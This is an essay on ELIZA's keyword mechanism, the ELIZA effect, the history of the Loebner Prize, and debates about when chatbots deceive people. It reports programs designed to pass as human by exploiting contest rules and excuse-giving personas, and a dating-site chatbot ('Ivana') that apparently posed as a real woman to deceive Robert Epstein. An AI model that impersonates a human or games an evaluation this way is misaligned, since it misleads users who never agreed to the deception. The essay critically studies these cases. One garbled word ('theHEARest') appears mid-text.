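# The Loebner Prize, the ELIZA effect and arguments about chatbots deceiving people

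## How ELIZA gave people the impression of being understood

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest, held from 1991 to 2019, for the computer program that judges found most human-like in typed conversation. It was a form of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with hidden partners and tries to tell the human from the machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 because he thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would do well enough at the test that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

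Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s, a quarter of a century before the Loebner Prize began. Historians usually count it as the first chatbot. Users typed to it on a typewriter connected to a mainframe, and its best-known script, DOCTOR, made it reply like a psychotherapist. Some users apparently felt that it understood them. The term "ELIZA effect" now refers to the tendency to read more understanding or feeling into a program's words than the program has.

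Two errors about chatbots are easily confused. One is mistaken identity, which is believing that the chatbot is human. The other is attribution of mind, which is crediting it with understanding, feeling or consciousness while knowing that it is a machine. A Turing test measures only mistaken identity, so a judge could identify the machine within a minute and still come away feeling that it had listened.

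### The DOCTOR script

Weizenbaum published the program's procedure in *ELIZA* (1966), with the whole script in an appendix, so a reader can work out by hand why the program replied as it did. He hoped that readers who saw how it worked would stop thinking of it as intelligent.

ELIZA scans a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. The longest list at the time held about fifty. Keywords are ranked, and the highest-ranked one in the sentence determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" may be keywords. If "I" ranked higher, the reply would be "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because he thought people who talk in universals usually have a particular person in mind, so the reply can be "Who in particular are you thinking of". In the DOCTOR script, "computer" and related words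 rank highest.

During the same scan, the program swaps the pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". When it reaches a comma or full stop, it deletes everything after that point if it has already found a keyword, and everything before it if it hasn't, so it never uses more than one phrase in a reply.

Each keyword has a list of patterns that split a sentence into numbered parts, and each pattern has a list of reply templates that reuse some of those parts. Take "My mother takes care of me", from the sample conversation in the paper. After the swap it reads "your mother takes care of you", with "my" as the governing keyword. The first pattern under "my" looks for "your" followed, at any distance, by a word with the tag "family":

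(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)

ELIZA's script tags "mother" as a family word, and this tag is the only information the program has about mothers. When a user types "My mother takes care of me", ELIZA swaps the pronouns to get "your mother takes care of you". It then matches this sentence against the pattern "0 your 0 [family word] 0", in which a zero stands for any number of words, including none. The pattern divides the sentence into five parts: nothing, "your", nothing, "mother", and "takes care of you". One of the pattern's reply templates is "who else in your family" followed by part five, which produces "Who else in your family takes care of you".

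ELIZA uses a pattern's reply templates in order before it repeats any. In the sample conversation, an earlier remark about the user's mother triggers the first template, "Tell me more about your family". "My father" then triggers the third, "Your father", and "My father is afraid of everybody" triggers the fourth, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father". To a reader following the exchange, ELIZA seems like a therapist closing in on a theme because the first four replies on its list happen to fit the conversation.

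When a sentence contains no keyword, the program can print a stock phrase such as "Please go on". When "my" is the keyword the program selects from a sentence, it also makes a second reply from that sentence and stores it in a queue. If a later input has no keyword and an internal counter is in the right state, the program prints the oldest reply in the queue. The last reply in the sample conversation, which looks the most like insight, comes from this queue. The user types "Bullies", which contains no keyword, and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program had made that question from the user's third line.

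Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a therapist can act as if he knew almost nothing about the world. He modelled ELIZA's role on the therapy of Carl Rogers, in which the client does most of the talking. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, whether or not it is true. The speaker also credits the partner with background knowledge and the ability to reason. Weizenbaum noted that ELIZA performed best when users had been told beforehand to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so some of the effect came from the instructions. He thought that users would excuse odd replies for a while, but that their whole image of the partner might collapse if the excuses piled up or contradicted one another.

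### Weizenbaum on fooling people

Weizenbaum's interest in this was older than ELIZA. In 1962, while at General Electric, he wrote a two-page article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a simple strategy for gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, reprints its opening, in which Weizenbaum remarked that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. He then proposed a measure:

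success = share of observers fooled × time until they catch on

A program that fools 40 per cent of its observers for five minutes therefore does exactly as well as one that fools 10 per cent for twenty. Weizenbaum meant the formula partly as a dig at his colleagues, but it also differs from Turing's prediction, which fixed the time at five minutes and estimated only the share of people fooled. Weizenbaum let both vary. The two men were also concerned with different errors. Turing's was mistaking a computer for a person. Weizenbaum's observers knew they were playing gomoku against a computer, but they were wrong about the sort of process that chose its moves, and once they understood that process they called it merely mechanical.

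In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum suggested experiments in which subjects believe that a person at another typewriter is replying, while the experimenter makes the program worse in steps to find the point at which they stop believing this. He also asked what subjects would come to believe about the program if they were told it was a machine. He reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but did not say how many or what they had been told at the start. People were beginning to base important decisions on computer output, and Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" that, if a program could so easily seem to understand, they might also credit it with judgment.

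A year later, Weizenbaum seemed less sure that machines simply lack understanding. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that absolute understanding is impossible for humans and machines alike, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

By 1976 Weizenbaum's tone had changed. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote of his surprise that very short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Shrager objects to this kind of diagnosis. He argues that users were assigning meaning to what they heard, as people always do, and that misreadings are common and usually easy to correct. I am inclined to agree with Shrager, based on Weizenbaum's own evidence, because the boat-ride example shows the ordinary charity people extend in conversation. A delusion should survive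 correction, and theHEARest evidence of that in the 1966 paper is the remark that some subjects were hard to convince, which is about mistaking the program for a person. Whether the other users were deceived or were playing along is a separate question.

### The secretary who asked him to leave

The most famous evidence for the effect is a single anecdote that Weizenbaum published in 1967. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time, asked one day to try it. After a few sentences, she asked him if he would mind leaving the room. Weizenbaum added that she knew, of course, that she was talking to a machine.

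The details differ between tellings. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of a team that has studied ELIZA's history since 2021, quote the 1967 version and the 1976 version, in which she simply "started conversing with it". In a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible used, Weizenbaum says he asked her to his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder to make sure everything was working.

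A woman typing something personal while her boss reads over her shoulder has good reason to want him gone, whatever she thinks of the program. She may have felt understood, or she may have been curious about ELIZA and embarrassed in front of him. None of the three versions includes her explanation, and he is the only source for the story.

Berry and Ciston tried to find the secretary. They went through four years of support-staff lists for Project MAC, the MIT computing project whose machine ran ELIZA, and considered whether she might be a composite of several users or a running joke. An informant who had worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s claimed to have met ELIZA through her, but this did not lead them to a name. In August 2024 they added that they believed they knew who she was "with a high degree of certainty" and were debating how to acknowledge her, but they did not name her. Their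 statement is some reason to think she existed, but it doesn't establish what she thought of the program.

Later writers often treat Weizenbaum's secretary and the "young lady" of the sample conversation in his 1966 paper as the same person. In an archive copy of that conversation dated 22 March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, not her mother as in the paper. Berry and Ciston found hand-edited copies and think Weizenbaum likely assembled the published text from more than one session.

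How ELIZA worked is much better documented than how people reacted to it. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they found an original printout in Weizenbaum's papers and got the program running again on an emulated IBM 7094, so anyone can now check how it responds to a given sentence. At least one group besides Weizenbaum described people's reactions. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, who used ELIZA to study two-person communication, wrote in 1967 that such plausible conversation "often leads to dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer". Shrager, who quotes them, also reports that transcripts of their subjects' sessions survive. Their account independently supports Weizenbaum's but gives no figures. Nobody in the 1960s seems to have published what share of users credited ELIZA with understanding, or for how long, and the 1962 formula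 requires both numbers.

### A research platform that became a chatbot

If Shrager is right, ELIZA's purpose was to collect such numbers. He argues that Weizenbaum built it as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, and that DOCTOR was only the demonstration. The title of the 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. The proposed experiments are also consistent with Shrager's account, as is an unpublished outline signed by Weizenbaum that begins by observing that people can believe themselves understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment.

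Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, and copies of the demonstration spread beyond his control. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote his own version from the published description, and it was passed around on the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed another version, short enough for hobbyists to type in at home. For about fifty years, the ELIZA people knew was one of these later versions.

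The case is stronger on what ELIZA could do than on what Weizenbaum wanted. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a 1993 interview in which he called the gomoku program a forerunner of ELIZA that helped establish his "status as a charlatan or con man", and said that in ELIZA he had bundled all his tricks together. He also insisted that he had always explained the tricks. A recollection from thirty years later should probably count for less than an outline written at the time. The two are also compatible, since he needed a working illusion before he could experiment on it.

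The book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), by eight authors including Shrager, Berry and Ciston, prints the recovered source code beside scripts that had been missing for decades, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026). Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) count at least five major versions of ELIZA and list scripts for mathematics tutoring, psychiatric research and a parody of Nixon. The code also differs in small ways from the description in the 1966 paper. For example, the program cuts a sentence at "but" just as it does at a comma. The source code of the later versions, which could run several scripts at once, is still lost.

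The other scripts matter for the ELIZA effect because they allow a comparison of the same program with and without the therapist persona. A pupil whose mathematics tutor says "Tell me about fractions" can assume that the question has a purpose, just as a patient talking to DOCTOR can. But the pupil will eventually need answers that require knowledge, which the patient may never need.

### The name

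People were using the phrase "ELIZA effect" on online forums by 1991, and two scholars then gave it the definitions that later writers repeat. In a 1995 book, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a susceptibility to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers put together. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, in *Life on the Screen*, described a tendency to "treat responsive computer programs as more intelligent than they really are". She attributed this to how little interactivity people need before they project their own complexity onto a program. Hofstadter's definition would also cover text that readers can't reply to, because it isn't limited to responsive programs as Turkle's is. Under both definitions, people can experience the effect while knowing that the program isn't a person.

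Both definitions assume that someone can say how much the program understands. For ELIZA, the published fifty-keyword script settles that. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* (2026), Gleick applies the term to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who knew he was talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and, after many hours, told it that it was conscious. Gleick calls this a delusion, which requires him to take a position on whether Claude is conscious without a comparable script to settle the question.

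## How the Loebner Prize rewarded programs for seeming human

Judges in the Loebner Prize had to work out whether they were typing to a person or a program, whereas ELIZA's users mostly knew that they were typing to a machine.

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, suggested an annual Turing test to his friend Robert Epstein in 1985. Epstein, a psychologist at the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, tells the story in the first chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009). Loebner pledged $100,000 in prize money, and a committee spent almost two years working out how to hold the contest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the committee, and Weizenbaum was a member.

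### The 1991 contest

The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. The fullest critical account is Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), which draws partly on his day there as a referee. The committee saw that no program had a chance in Turing's original test, so it added two rules to help the programs. Conversation at each terminal was limited to a single topic, and judges had to talk as they naturally would with another person, without "trickery or guile".

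The referees found these rules hard to apply. Someone suggested asking whether a judge might say the same thing to a stranger on a plane. By that test, if the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. During the contest a judge asked Cynthia Clay, whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether this was on topic, she answered "His brooding" and went back to the plays.

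Clay was a confederate, a hidden human who takes part alongside the programs. The organisers had planned for four confederates and six programs, but faulty equipment left them with two confederates. According to Shieber, the resulting delay also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven, but according to Epstein's chapter, judges changed terminals about every thirteen minutes. The organisers had found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that required little more than typing ability, and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science.

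The ban on trickery probably helped the programs more than the restricted topics did. After the contest, Shieber asked Joseph Weintraub, who had written the winning program, how he would unmask it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this broke the rule, so Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke it.

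### How a program could win without fooling anyone

Each judge ranked all eight partners from least to most human-like, and the program with the best average rank won $1,500. Judges also drew a line in their rankings between the partners they took for computers and those they took for humans. The organisers recorded these lines but did not use them to award the prize.

In an invented example, ten judges each rank two humans and six programs from most to least human-like. Five judges rank program B first, the two humans second and third, and program A fourth, and they draw their lines after third place. The other five rank the humans first and second, program A third and program B last, and they draw their lines after second place.

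| | First five judges | Other five judges | Average rank | Judges fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 4th | 3rd | 3.5 | 0 |
| Program B | 1st | 8th | 4.5 | 5 |

Program A wins, although it fooled nobody and B fooled half the panel. Epstein remembers the rule as using the median rank instead of the average, but the median and average are equal here, so A would still win.

Loebner insisted on holding a contest every year and awarding a prize each time. One program therefore had to win even if none fooled any judge, and winning meant only that judges had found it more human-like than that year's other entrants. The $100,000 prize was for a program that could pass for a human in a test without topic restrictions. In Epstein's plan, the program's median rank had to equal or beat a human confederate's, which would have been easier against a confederate whom judges found unconvincing. Loebner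 later offered $25,000 for a more limited version of the test, but no program ever won either prize.

### What the judges got wrong

In 1991 the two humans took the top two places and Weintraub's program came third. Weintraub's program also fooled the most judges, so the first contest did not produce the split in the invented case. The ten judges made 60 judgments about programs and mistook a program for a human in eight of them. Five of those mistakes were about Weintraub's program. The other five programs passed as human in three judgments out of 50, two about a program that discussed relationship problems and one about a simulated seven-year-old.

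Shieber counts three judges who took Clay for a computer. At least one of them thought that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Epstein counted only two such judges in a 1992 letter, which Shieber quotes, but three in a later chapter. He adds in the chapter that Clay's replies appeared in bursts, as computer output might, and that she often quoted long passages word for word.

The instructions may have caused some of the errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two partners were human and at least two were programs. With only two humans left, a judge who took Clay for a computer had to take some program for a human. Shieber thought that this might explain one or two of the eight errors, and Epstein replied that it could have happened in exactly two cases. Two judges, however, ignored the instruction and counted only one partner as human.

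An audience of about 200 watched the conversations on large screens. Of the 77 who filled in forms, only five labelled Weintraub's program a human, compared with five of the ten judges. Epstein suggests that the audience did better because its members could talk to one another. People who claimed to know computer science ranked the terminals much as everyone else did.

Several judges had tried ELIZA at their interviews, and more than one found the contest programs disappointing afterward. Most of the programs still used ELIZA's keyword and pronoun tricks a quarter of a century later. A reporter nevertheless wrote that Weizenbaum was "disturbed" by how easily the programs fooled people.

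### Characters that excuse mistakes

Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which is really a style of talking, so a judge could take an irrelevant reply as whimsy and one that happened to fit as wit. When one judge asked whether it was repeating things for laughs, the program apologised and blamed a missing electronic organiser. It also imitated human typing, with mistakes and corrections, better than any other entrant.

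Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. In an experiment published in 1972, Colby and colleagues showed psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. The usual explanation is that paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum made the point by announcing his own model of infantile autism, which ran on a typewriter with no computer attached and never responded. This was a little unfair to PARRY, which kept track of the conversation and gave angrier replies when provoked, but the experiment doesn't show whether those abilities helped fool the psychiatrists or whether silence would have worked as well.

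DOCTOR's role as a therapist had excused it from knowing anything about boats, and the characters in the contest similarly excused incoherence. Epstein compares Weintraub's program to a jester and notes that people are just as tolerant of young children and absent-minded professors. The simulated seven-year-old said it didn't know in reply to four questions in a row about school and gymnastics. When the judge objected that it was supposed to be a gymnast, it replied, "Learning is fun." These answers might pass for those of a bored child, though they would seem like the output of a broken program if the character were an adult.

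Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, used a character to limit what judges would ask about. Hutchens (1996), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, describes the character as a night cleaner who worked during prime-time television and barely read. The cleaner was in trouble over a stolen radio and brought this up early, so that judges would ask questions Whalen had already written answers to.

In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic restriction and let judges ask trick questions. All the judges that year worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. The programs did considerably worse, and Whalen lost to Weintraub, who won for the fourth time in five years. Whalen concluded that judges had less patience with "I don't know" than with a non sequitur. The open format made the programs much easier to recognise, but the annual prize still went to a program that talked nonsense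 fluently.

Jason Hutchens set out to show how little work a winning program needed. He gave himself one month and began by reading transcripts of the earlier contests. He found that the biggest giveaway was programs repeating themselves word for word, so he made sure that his program, HeX, never did. He wrote jokes for it to print when judges tried arithmetic or nonsense words, and hundreds of templates for turning a judge's sentence into a vague reply. He also took a tip from a human confederate who had been rated the most human participant in 1994 and attributed this to having been irritable and rude.

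Hutchens, whose program HeX won in 1996, called his entries "nothing more than glorious hacks" and argued that if a month's work could beat programs that had taken years, the contest had the wrong structure. He had understood what the rules rewarded, and his win is better evidence of it than any outsider's argument. He still enjoyed the contest and planned to enter again.

Programs continued to pose as invented characters. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1997 winner, *Converse*, narrowly beat a program that posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on an island and asking for help online. *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005) lists another teenage character, Eugene Goostman, among the four finalists in the 2005 contest. Its makers presented it as a Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its odd English and gaps in its knowledge. Two of them, Eugene Demchenko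 and Vladimir Veselov, wrote a half-joking chapter for Epstein's book on how to exploit judges' weaknesses and personal styles.

In 2008, Goostman fooled one of the judges, Will Pavia, a journalist from *The Times*. *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008) quotes Pavia's account of meeting Veselov afterwards and seeing the program's database, which included a file on the novelist Kurt Vonnegut and a list of plausible things to say about the rapper Eminem. The program also competed elsewhere, most famously at a 2014 event in London, where it convinced a third of the judges that it was human.

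### The argument over the prize

Shieber thought that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks" and that better rules would not fix this. He argued that prizes work when they have a clear purpose and the task lies just beyond current technology. His example was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British engineer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977 without needing any new basic science. He then imagined an annual prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner puts springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so the next year's entrants build bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress.

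The last detail was aimed at Epstein, who had said after the 1991 contest that there had been little progress since ELIZA. Shieber thought the progress was real but scattered across small results that no yearly contest could detect.

Loebner replied in the same issue of the journal that an annual prize left time for long-term work because there would always be another contest. He added that a serious effort to fly with springs might have produced better springs, which would have made Mozart's coach ride to Vienna less painful. Salon's *Artificial stupidity*, a 2003 article on the prize, quotes him on the quality of the early winners: "Their inadequacies are incentives for others to enter the contest."

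Loebner was right that the contest attracted hobbyists, but the early contests did not support his larger claim. Shieber reports that in 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and that Weintraub won again with the same strategy under the topic "men vs. women". The programs that eventually did well in Turing tests were large language models, which came from research unconnected to the prize.

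His other defence was that philosophers had discussed Turing's test for decades and nobody had formally run it. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Colby's psychiatrists had already tried to tell a program from people, although they read transcripts instead of asking their own questions. The 1991 contest had its own restrictions, which is why Hutchens dates the first real Turing test to 1995.

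Shieber also blamed the contest for misleading the public. One headline in 1991 read "Computer fools half of human panel", and another called the test a breakthrough. The first was accurate about Weintraub's program but omitted the other five programs and the rules that had protected all six. Weintraub then advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test" until Dennett, on behalf of the committee, threatened to sue. Discover (1992) was less impressed, contrasting the near-genius machines suggested by the advance publicity with the "handful of programs" that competed, though it said the contest had usefully revived the question of what machine intelligence would be. Loebner considered the publicity a benefit because it introduced the Turing test to a wide public. Shieber replied that publicity is not the same as understanding, and the headlines support him.

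In 1995 Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to the first person who got Loebner to end it. Loebner pointed out that the contest would end when a program won the grand prize, and Minsky would then owe that program's author $100. So he jokingly announced that Minsky was now a co-sponsor, but he didn't address the complaint about publicity.

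Dennett defended the contest on other grounds, telling Shieber that it would teach little about AI for a long time but might teach "some non-negligible things about social psychology". Shieber objected that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. This is a fair objection to any firm conclusion, such as an estimate of how often people in general mistake programs for humans, but it has less force against Dennett's more modest hope. One contest was enough to show that judges can reject a human for knowing too much Shakespeare, which few people would have predicted.

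Dennett proposed adding a qualifying round, modelled on the compulsory "school figures" in ice skating, in which programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to or fill in the unstated premises of arguments. Only those that did well would go on to entertain the public. Loebner refused, and Dennett resigned, as did the rest of the committee. In Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), Dennett compares the contest to a race to the bottom of a mountain that the first car over the cliff can win, and says that nobody would enter a Ferrari in it.

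It isn't clear that school figures would have saved the contest. Shieber had warned that any test easy enough for the programs of the time would reward shortcuts. At a series of conferences where researchers competed to extract information from messages, entrants had turned to keyword-spotting and templates even though the organisers had spent years designing the tests. But testing programs on pronouns would have made it harder for them to win with whimsical conversation.

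### How the contest changed

After the committee left, different institutions hosted the contest, usually with a new committee that had to start from scratch, so the rules changed. Judges had 5 minutes with each partner in 2003, more than 20 with each pair in the next few years, 5 with each pair in 2008 and 25 from 2010.

Turing had predicted that by 2000 questioners would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. Dartmouth College hosted the contest that year, and The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) reports that judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen, so the programs fell well short. The contest no longer restricted topics, which makes this a fairer check on Turing's prediction than the 1991 result.

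Loebner believed he had removed every flaw in the contest that he could. In *Re: Turing Test question*, an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) asked Harnad to name any flaws beyond those in the Turing test itself. Harnad had just complained that the test should not be about "fooling some of the people some of the time", and had partly blamed Turing. In *Letters*, Loebner (2003) repeated the challenge to Salon's readers, asking how the contest differed from what Turing had described now that the "horrible rule" about topics was gone.

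Turing asked how often questioners would identify the computer, but the annual Loebner Prize went to the best-ranked program no matter how often they identified it. Loebner also made the grand prize harder than Turing's typed test by requiring the winner to handle sound and images. He thought this was closer to Turing's intentions, but Hutchens complained that it put the money out of reach and removed the main reason to enter.

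In 2008 the winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges. The organisers had set a threshold of 30 per cent, so one more judge would have been enough. They derived the threshold from Turing's forecast that interrogators would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly, which he had not offered as a pass mark. Elbot's author, Fred Roberts, did not think the program was doing anything like thinking, and compared it to a magic trick that stops being magic once you know how it works.

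Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, criticised the judging as well as the programs. Their subtitle calls the test an impossible challenge "for All Machines and Some Judges". Each judge had five minutes to question a human and a program at the same time, or about two and a half minutes for each, which allowed only a few questions. With twelve judges, one person's poor choice of questions moved the result by more than eight percentage points. The contest's best defence is that Turing himself specified five minutes and an average questioner. But he was predicting an average, and twelve judges are too few to measure one.

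Later organisers did more to test the programs before the final. In 2007 Loebner had asked entrants what a hammer was for, but they could get in without giving an intelligent answer. By 2018 a score decided who got in. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) prints the questions, answers and marks. A program called Aidan got two points for replying "nice to meet you" to "Good afternoon". Asked next whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, it replied "really, tell me more" and got zero. That reply might have worked for ELIZA, since a therapist could have said it. The selection round resembled the school figures Dennett had proposed about 25 years earlier, although its questions were much easier than the ones he had in mind.

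The final contest, in 2019, had no confederates. AISB, the British AI society that had run the prize since 2014, made it part of a four-day public event at Swansea University. Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku won as the most human-like chatbot, its fifth victory (AISB, 2019). Visitors knew that every entrant was a program, so they could not mistake one for a person. They voted for the program that seemed most human to them, and the vote did not record whether they thought it understood anything they typed.

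## When does a chatbot deceive someone?

In the 1991 contest, some judges took Joseph Weintraub's program for a person, as he had hoped, and some took Cynthia Clay for a computer, although she had answered them honestly. *Deceitful Media* (Natale, 2021) cites a broad definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", which would make Clay a deceiver. *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) quotes a narrower definition, which requires someone to control information on purpose to create the false belief. The narrower definition is closer to what people usually mean by deception.

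Anyone who alleges deception should therefore show more than that someone was mistaken. They should say who holds the false belief, what it is, what caused it, whether anyone intended it and whether the person had agreed to risk being mistaken.

The judges who fell for Weintraub's program believed that one particular conversation partner was human. Weintraub intended the program to cause this belief, and it did, with some help from the rule against trickery. But being fooled was more like losing at poker than being defrauded, because the judges had volunteered to spend the day trying to distinguish people from programs and lost nothing by being wrong.

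The contest's publicity, rather than a chatbot, may have misled people who read that a computer had fooled half of a panel. These readers had not agreed to be fooled. If they concluded that machines could now pass for people, they did so from a headline that left out the contest's restrictions. The headline writers may only have been careless. Weintraub's advertisement of his program as the first to pass the Turing test looks more deliberate, since he knew the rules.

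Ordinary users are harder to place, because some of them know that they are talking to a machine and some don't.

### Chatbots that pass as people

Robert Epstein, the contest's first director, once corresponded with a chatbot without knowing it. According to *From Russia, with Love* (2007), he answered an online dating profile that showed a slim brunette who supposedly lived near him in California. "Ivana" replied warmly, admitted that she lived in Russia, and wrote in broken English about her parents, her friends and her feelings for him. After two months he began to worry, because she never phoned and was vague about meeting. She also never mentioned films or books, and she ignored a remark about Vladimir Putin.

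In January she described a walk in a park in Nizhny Novgorod. Epstein looked up the weather, found that it was 12 degrees Fahrenheit (−11 °C) and snowing heavily, and asked her about it. She ignored that too. Finally he sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed "With love", and got back another long letter about her mother.

The correspondence had lasted nearly four months. Epstein blamed his own wish to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him. He also credited the programming, because the chatbot posed as someone who wrote English badly, much as Eugene Goostman did, and this lowered his expectations. Epstein was editing a 600-page book on the Turing test at the time, but his expertise didn't help him until he suspected that he was writing to a program. Testing that suspicion by typing gibberish would have broken the contest's rules in 1991.

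He never traced the programmer. A person sending form letters to dozens of men would also have ignored his questions and gibberish, so the evidence doesn't quite prove that Ivana was a chatbot. Either way, someone apparently set out to convince him that Ivana was a real woman who was fond of him, and he hadn't agreed to take part in a Turing test when he joined the dating service.

Impersonation can also be nearly harmless. In 2018 Google played a recording in which its Duplex system, speaking with humanlike pauses and hesitations, booked an appointment at a hair salon. The employee who took the call seemed to think she was talking to a person. Natale reports that some critics called this "straight up, deliberate deception", while others suspected Google of faking the demonstration. If the call was real, the employee formed a false belief without having agreed to that risk, but she probably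 lost nothing by taking the booking.

Daniel Dennett, who had chaired the first Loebner Prize committee, wanted to ban such impersonations altogether. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) called fake people generated by AI "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", in a passage that Daily Nous reprinted in *Dennett on AI*. He argued that companies should be liable for creating them and that the law should forbid both making them and passing them on. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, he favoured the harshest punishments morality permits, which for him did not include death. The blog suggests that some of his unease came from the DigiDan project, in which researchers trained a language model on his writings.

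He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. In his view, counterfeit people distract and confuse us and exploit fears that we find hard to resist, which gives the powerful a way to control our attention. We might then consent to our own subjugation without being informed. In a blog post also called *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, Wadler (2023) thought the proposal sensible and asked whether anyone was campaigning for such a law.

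This argument doesn't justify a total ban. Propagandists can misinform voters without impersonating anyone, and a chatbot that poses as a person to book haircuts doesn't misinform voters. However, one operator can use chatbots to pose as thousands of friends or constituents, and people who learn of this have some reason to doubt the real ones. That is a good reason to make chatbots identify themselves, but not to object to a chatbot whose users already know what it is.

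In *Dawkins convinced by the ghosts in the machine*, Brown (2026) recalls hearing Dennett predict in 2004 that people would one day say, "Of course computers are conscious. They're good company." Dennett thought philosophers would then have to work very hard to maintain the difference.

### Users who know that it is a machine

Weizenbaum thought people could know they were talking to a machine and still be misled. In his view, ELIZA's users unconsciously took its questions as signs of interest and concern, even though they knew the program had neither. He wrote that the story of the secretary who asked him to leave showed how well ELIZA maintained "the illusion of understanding". He later called computerised psychotherapy an "obscene idea". John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, called Weizenbaum's position "moralistic and incoherent".

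It is hard to show that someone holds an unconscious belief, because they will deny it and their behaviour usually has other explanations. Douglas Hofstadter illustrated the ELIZA effect with a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU". Someone might answer "you're welcome" without believing, even unconsciously, that the machine is grateful.

Sherry Turkle takes Weizenbaum's side in her 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy*. Gleick prints her line "Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception" as a pull quote in his review. Her reason, given in a lecture also called *Artificial Intimacy* (Turkle, 2023), is that chatbots can offer only "pretend empathy" because they have never lived a human life and feel none of the love or loss that people describe to them. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, quotes her as saying that once people feel connected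 to a robot, they come to believe that it is a living thing with some affection for them, or even love.

Turkle also argues that this is harmful. The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy* quotes her saying that chatbots "optimized for empathy and engagement did the most harm", since they missed signs of paranoia and disordered thinking. In a podcast interview with Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, she warned that people start to judge one another by what a chatbot can deliver.

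The harm she describes doesn't always depend on deception. Someone could come to prefer a chatbot to their friends because it answers at three in the morning and never gets bored, while believing nothing false about it. Reminding them that it is a machine would do little good. Turkle herself has described a graduate student who would have traded in her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it produced "caring behavior", and who asked only for the behaviour. The claim about the word "I" is also too broad, because a program that prints "I did not understand that" misleads hardly anyone.

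Turkle's early observations don't fit well with the idea that users were misled. In *The Second Self* (1984), she reported that some people tried to trick ELIZA into giving responses that exposed it as a mere machine. Many more avoided questions they knew would confuse it, because they wanted to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them.

Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued in 2008 that the illusion is flimsy and that long conversations with ELIZA turn into play. Users either goad the program into saying something ridiculous or help it stay coherent, and either way they are taking part in a kind of fiction. His argument is convincing for ELIZA, whose mistakes kept reminding people that it was a program. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes, so a user who starts out playing may not get that reminder.

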